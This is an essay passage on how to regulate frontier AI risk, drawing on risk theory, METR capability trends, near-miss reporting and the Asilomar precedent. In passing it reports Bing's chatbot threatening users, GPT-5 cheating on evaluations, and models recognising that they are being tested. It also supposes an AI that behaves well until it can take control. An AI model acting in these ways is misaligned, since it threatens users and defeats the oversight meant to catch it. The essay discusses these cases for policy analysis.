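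The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was the best-known defender of trial and error. He had argued in an article that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all, and in April 1979, days after the accident at Three Mile Island, he wrote a letter to American Scientist about it. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) wrote that the accident had not refuted him. He thought accidents showed that risk was a normal part of life.

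Wildavsky developed the argument nine years later in *Searching for Safety* (1988). Its chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience* compares two strategies. In anticipation, a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers. Resilience is the ability to cope with dangers once they have appeared, and to recover. Banning a drug is anticipation, while having an industry that can quickly develop drugs for new diseases is resilience. Wildavsky usually preferred resilience because the future is so uncertain. A government that guards against ten imagined dangers may spend its money on the wrong ones, and will have less left when an unexpected one arrives. If it also forbids experiments until someone proves them safe, it loses whatever people would have learned from them, including how to reduce existing dangers.

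Wildavsky allowed exceptions to his preference for resilience. He thought anticipation was better where people know what will go wrong, when, how and how badly, and can act on that knowledge, and he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Nobody knows these things about an AI catastrophe, so his test favors resilience. But resilience depends on recovery, so it cannot be the better strategy for a disaster that makes recovery impossible.

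Katzman (1988), in the Cato Journal's *Book Reviews*, was sympathetic to Wildavsky but thought good risk management needed both anticipation and resilience. He wrote that anticipation works for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic. For unfamiliar ones it is difficult or even impossible, so a general capacity to respond to emergencies may be better value. This leaves out technologies that are both unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic, as frontier AI may be. Standards can still help there by requiring resilience, such as by making developers prove every few months that they can shut down their models. Such a drill is useful whatever goes wrong, so a standard can require it without anyone having to predict the specific disaster.

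### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that affects both strategies. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive. The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become visible only as people deploy it widely and build other things around it, which also makes it hard to change. FedRAMP's reviewers were at this later stage when they approved GCC High despite their doubts.

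Collingridge also proposed ways out of the dilemma that did not depend on better prediction. He wanted societies to choose technologies they could correct easily, keep alternatives available, make systems tolerate errors, and prefer many small units to a few huge ones. Later writers tend to neglect these proposals, according to Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

How easily a frontier AI model can be withdrawn depends on how it is released and used. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within minutes, which is far easier than recalling an aircraft. But once the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can keep a copy and no regulator can recall them all. Even a hosted model becomes hard to withdraw if hospitals and banks have no substitute. A standard could require them to keep a substitute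 before anyone knows how the model might fail.

The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy is about the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, when a technology is still easy to control but its harms are hard to predict. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's first frontier AI bill in 2024, he said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, argued that year that governments should require a high standard of evidence for risks before adopting "highly committal" policies. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further, calling estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence meaningless because there are no past cases to check them against.

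Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence can stop the evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of it and decide what to release. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on how it happened, so other developers learned little from it.

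Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind and a nutrition label is the second. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to delay limits on what developers may do, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly. They list 15 process rules for AI, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety. The state laws described in the previous section have since added several.

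Some of their argument is weaker. They liken a 2024 letter opposing the California bill to a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress that the case against tobacco was unproven. But by 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and there is no such evidence about AI catastrophes. They also note that five of the 17 researchers had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not make the researchers' argument wrong.

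The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. In a new version of their argument, published in Science in July 2025, Bommasani and colleagues urged governments to encourage testing before release, more disclosure and protection for outside researchers. Most of these measures would fit on Casper's list. The two sides still disagree about rules that would stop a company from releasing a model. The International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described the problem in January 2025 as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on thin evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless, but if they wait for proof, a sudden advance could leave them no time to act.

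### Would a smaller disaster come first?

People who are willing to wait usually assume that AI will cause some moderate disaster before it causes an enormous one. A simple model shows what this depends on. Suppose the deaths from AI incidents follow a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an incident rarer by the same factor. Among incidents that kill more than 100 people, the share that kill more than *x* is:

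(100 ÷ *x*)ᵃ

The exponent *a* sets how quickly incidents become rarer as the death toll rises. Among incidents with more than 100 deaths, the share with at least a million is (1/10,000)ᵃ, which is also the chance that the first incident above 100 deaths kills at least a million people.

| Exponent *a* | How much rarer an incident ten times as deadly is | Chance that the first incident above 100 deaths exceeds a million | Chance that the first ten all stay below a million |
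|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 1.8 times | 10% | 35% |

In the first two rows, a smaller disaster will almost certainly come first, but waiting for it is still unsafe. If *a* = 0.5 and no incident can kill more than the 8 billion people alive, only about 1 in 100 of these incidents would kill more than a million people. Those incidents would account for about 99% of the expected deaths. A policy of learning from the first disaster would therefore usually look sensible, but it could leave nearly all of the expected harm unaddressed.

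Data on other kinds of violence suggest realistic values for the exponent *a*. In 2009, Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman fitted power laws to many data sets. Their estimates correspond to an *a* of roughly 0.7 for wars, measured relative to the size of the countries fighting, and 1.4 for terrorist attacks. The chance that the first incident exceeds a million deaths would be about 1 in 600 with the value for wars and 1 in 400,000 with the value for terrorist attacks.

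Nobody knows which value suits AI, because there are no known AI incidents of this size to estimate it from. AI harms may not follow a power law. A power law model assumes that one unchanging process produces both small and large incidents, but AI systems are becoming more capable, so next year's worst case may be worse than anything in this year's data. Different harms also have different causes. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice harms its users one at a time, while an engineered virus may either die out after a few cases or spread around the world, with little in between. An AI system that had the goal of taking control and could plan might behave well until it predicted that it would succeed, in which case no medium-sized disaster would come first.

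But the worst outcomes could be rarer than a power law predicts, because people would probably switch systems off, close laboratories or start vaccinating after the first thousand deaths. The model is most useful for showing how much the case for waiting depends on an unknown number.

### How far AI moves while a committee drafts

A disaster could be survivable and full of lessons, and the lessons could still arrive too late. METR measures AI progress with what it calls a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which a model is likely to succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software-related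 tasks. If a committee needs 24 months to write a standard after an incident, and the trend continues, then:

24 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings, and 2⁶·⁷ ≈ 100

Models would be able to do tasks about a hundred times as long by the time the committee finished. The best public models had already reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, so a hundredfold increase would bring them to 2,700 hours, or about 16 months of full-time work.

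Many standards and mandates have taken about that long or longer. The table compares METR's current estimate with a doubling time of seven months, close to the average from 2019 to 2025.

| Period | Length | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the discovery of the SolarWinds attack to the attestation mandate | 21 months | 57 times | 8 times |
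| A two-year drafting cycle | 24 months | 100 times | 11 times |
| From the Commission's request for standards to EN 18286 | 38 months | 1,500 times | 43 times |

There are good reasons not to take these figures literally. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that going from tasks that take 3 minutes to tasks that take 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The easy range was about 2 to 30 minutes. The best models passed it long ago, so his finding casts more doubt on past growth than on the next hundredfold increase. But nobody has tested models on tasks that take thousands of hours, and the relationship between task length and difficulty could change again.

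The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the human experts took. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the doubling time of 3.6 months were off by 10%, the horizons would grow by a factor of between about 67 and 170 over two years.

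A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared popular extrapolations with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure was also growing more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. The research organisation Epoch AI also cautions, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers.

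Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already felt much too conservative, because a new model had reached about 12 hours (with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours). By November METR's figure was 27 hours on a different set of tasks, close to her original guess.

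Progress could also speed up further as AI does more of the research. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

A hundredfold longer horizon does not make a model a hundred times as dangerous, but even the slower trend could make a committee's rules impractical. After an incident, a committee might require a person to read everything a model did before anyone uses the result. That rule is sensible for a task that would take an expert three hours. Two years later, on the slower trend, the model's successor would be doing tasks that would take an expert more than 30 hours, and companies would skip the reading or hand it to another AI.

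Regulators can stop the use of a technology much faster than they can change the rules for it. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX within three days of the second crash, while the law reforming aircraft certification took another 21 months. If regulators already had the power to suspend an AI model, that power would therefore help more in a fast-moving emergency than a promise to write a standard afterwards.

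### Will small incidents give enough warning?

Small AI failures are common, and some look like early forms of the dangers that worry people. The British test described in the previous section, in which a model attacked a real software project, did no harm and gave researchers a case to study. People who think trial and error will be enough for AI can reasonably cite cases like this.

But investigators can learn from a small incident only about dangers that share its causes. They could study thousands of reports of chatbots inventing legal cases and learn almost nothing about whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Some failures also require an ability that models do not yet have. Until a model can break into a power company's network, there will be no minor break-ins by models to learn from, and the first model that can do it may be able to do it well.

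People can also mistake survival for safety. Casper and colleagues think the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions led engineers to neglect warnings before it broke apart on its tenth launch in January 1986. But the rubber seals that failed had come back damaged from several earlier shuttle flights, and engineers at the company that made the booster rockets argued against launching in the cold. The earlier seal incidents, though small, pointed to the right danger, but the shuttle programme treated each safe return as a sign that the damage was acceptable.

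Aviation has a system for collecting such warnings. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United told its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and controllers report near misses confidentially. NASA runs it because pilots did not trust the FAA, which could punish them. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it promptly, though this does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports.

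AI developers have stronger reasons than pilots to keep quiet. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice against putting dangers in writing, because a lawyer may one day show the document to a jury. They propose letting courts compare rival developers' documentation, so that careless developers look bad. This would encourage thorough records, but it could discourage anyone from volunteering a near miss. One compromise, based on the aviation rules, would be to protect prompt reports of honest mistakes but not concealment or actual harm.

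### Estimating how close a near miss came

A near miss is more useful if someone can work out how close it came to disaster. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at only 9% power and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes, so the plant suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that had designed the reactor warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the fuel, but the company did not send its customers new instructions in time. In March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the reactor was designed by the same company. The operators made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

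Six months before that accident, an expert review had recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission analyse such events systematically. It began doing so in 1979. The analysts treat whatever failed in an event as certain to have failed, then calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. Imagine that a plant's main cooling pumps stop and a backup takes over. If the backup fails one time in 100, and operators fail to start the last emergency pump one time in ten, then the chance of core damage was:

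1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

The commission counts an event as a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. The commission can therefore learn about meltdowns from plants that have not had one. The first study found 169 precursors at American reactors between 1969 and 1979.

The same method would be valuable for AI, but nobody has the numbers it requires. Reactor analysts have decades of records on pumps and valves, and a diagram of how each failure could lead to the next. A similar analysis of the malicious code in the British test would require knowing how often a maintainer approves such code, how often monitoring software misses it, and what an attacker could then do with it.

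Developers could measure some of this themselves. Suppose a company plants 1,000 harmful changes in its own code and its AI monitor misses 20, or 2%. If human reviewers miss 10% of harmful changes, and their misses are independent of the monitor's, the chance that a change gets past both is 0.2%. But if the reviewers rely on a second copy of the monitor, they may miss the same changes it does, and the chance could be close to 2%. Nuclear analysts face the same problem when one flood can disable two pumps.

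### Rules that take effect when a test result does

Model evaluations are meant to find a dangerous ability before it causes even a near miss. METR tested GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025, to judge whether it posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review the model's reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating but suggested that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading.

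Such tests can cover dangers that have not yet caused incidents, but they have weaknesses that a real disaster does not. METR had to rely partly on OpenAI's answers, and some newer models can recognise that they are being tested. The tests are also becoming expensive. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and cost more than $1 million. Tasks a hundred times as long would take 320,000 hours, or about 160 years of full-time work for one person.

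If evaluations are good enough, lawmakers can attach rules to them in advance. For example, a law could require a developer to protect a model's weights against theft by criminal gangs before release if the model gives novices substantial help with making a pathogen in a controlled trial. The companies' own frameworks already contain similar promises, and the International AI Safety Report discusses early-warning schemes based on the same idea. Such a rule would require little beyond the testing if the ability never appeared. A test result would bring the mandate into force, without the disaster that the weak form of the belief requires.

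The trigger has to leave time to act. Suppose developers run the trial every six months and need three more months to install the protection. An ability that grows as fast as METR's time horizon would increase in nine months by:

2^(9 ÷ 3.6) = 2²·⁵ ≈ 5.7 times

So the rule should take effect when the ability is less than a fifth of the dangerous level. But the ability to help with pathogens has no obvious scale for measuring a fifth, and it may improve in jumps. Anthropic has also admitted that tests often cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the law would have to specify what happens when the result is unclear. Treating unclear results as dangerous would give developers a reason to pay for better tests, while they would gain from vague tests if those results counted as safe.

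Current laws avoid the problem by relying on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Casper and colleagues defend this measure for rules about documents and reports, where a mistake only means extra paperwork for some companies. They agree that a rule against releasing a model needs a more careful analysis of costs and benefits.

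### What happened when biologists acted first

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Other scientists asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and spread, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They acknowledged that their concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

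About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976. Researchers had to match their precautions to the estimated danger, from an ordinary laboratory bench up to a sealed facility. For many experiments they also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous. They were binding only on researchers with NIH funding, who included most American academics in the field. Both the text and the mandate were anticipatory, since nobody was known to have fallen ill from recombinant DNA.

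The fears proved greatly exaggerated. NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria in a high-security laboratory. The viral DNA was far less infectious when carried by the bacteria than the ordinary virus was. In 1977, infectious disease specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not become a germ that causes epidemics. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only routine precautions.

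The false alarm delayed the field by a few years at most. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory because the rules required such high containment. The experiment failed because rat DNA contaminated it. Genentech, working with scientists at a California research hospital, avoided the restriction by using synthetic genes, which the guidelines did not cover, and made human insulin first. Regulators approved the insulin in 1982.

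This history suggests that a mistaken early rule need not be permanent, but it cannot show that early rules prevent catastrophes, because there was probably no catastrophe to prevent. The mistake was easy to correct because scientists could test their fear cheaply on mice, relatively few laboratories were doing the work, and an advisory committee could propose changes without waiting for Congress, which considered several bills on the subject in 1977 but passed none. The meeting had chosen to set aside biological weapons, which would have been much harder to agree on, whereas deliberate misuse is one of the main worries about AI. A two-year pause in AI could also cost a single company billions of dollars.

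Opponents of early AI rules can cite the Orange Book, which soon went out of date. Their objection is strongest against rules that prescribe a technique. A rule requiring developers to report serious near misses will probably stay useful longer than one that specifies how to filter a chatbot's answers. Setting a fixed date to review the rules also helps, as long as the reviewers have enough staff and evidence to do it.

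But if officials can easily correct a rule, they can also easily abandon it, as the White House did with the software attestation. The NIH at least had new evidence when it removed most of its restrictions.
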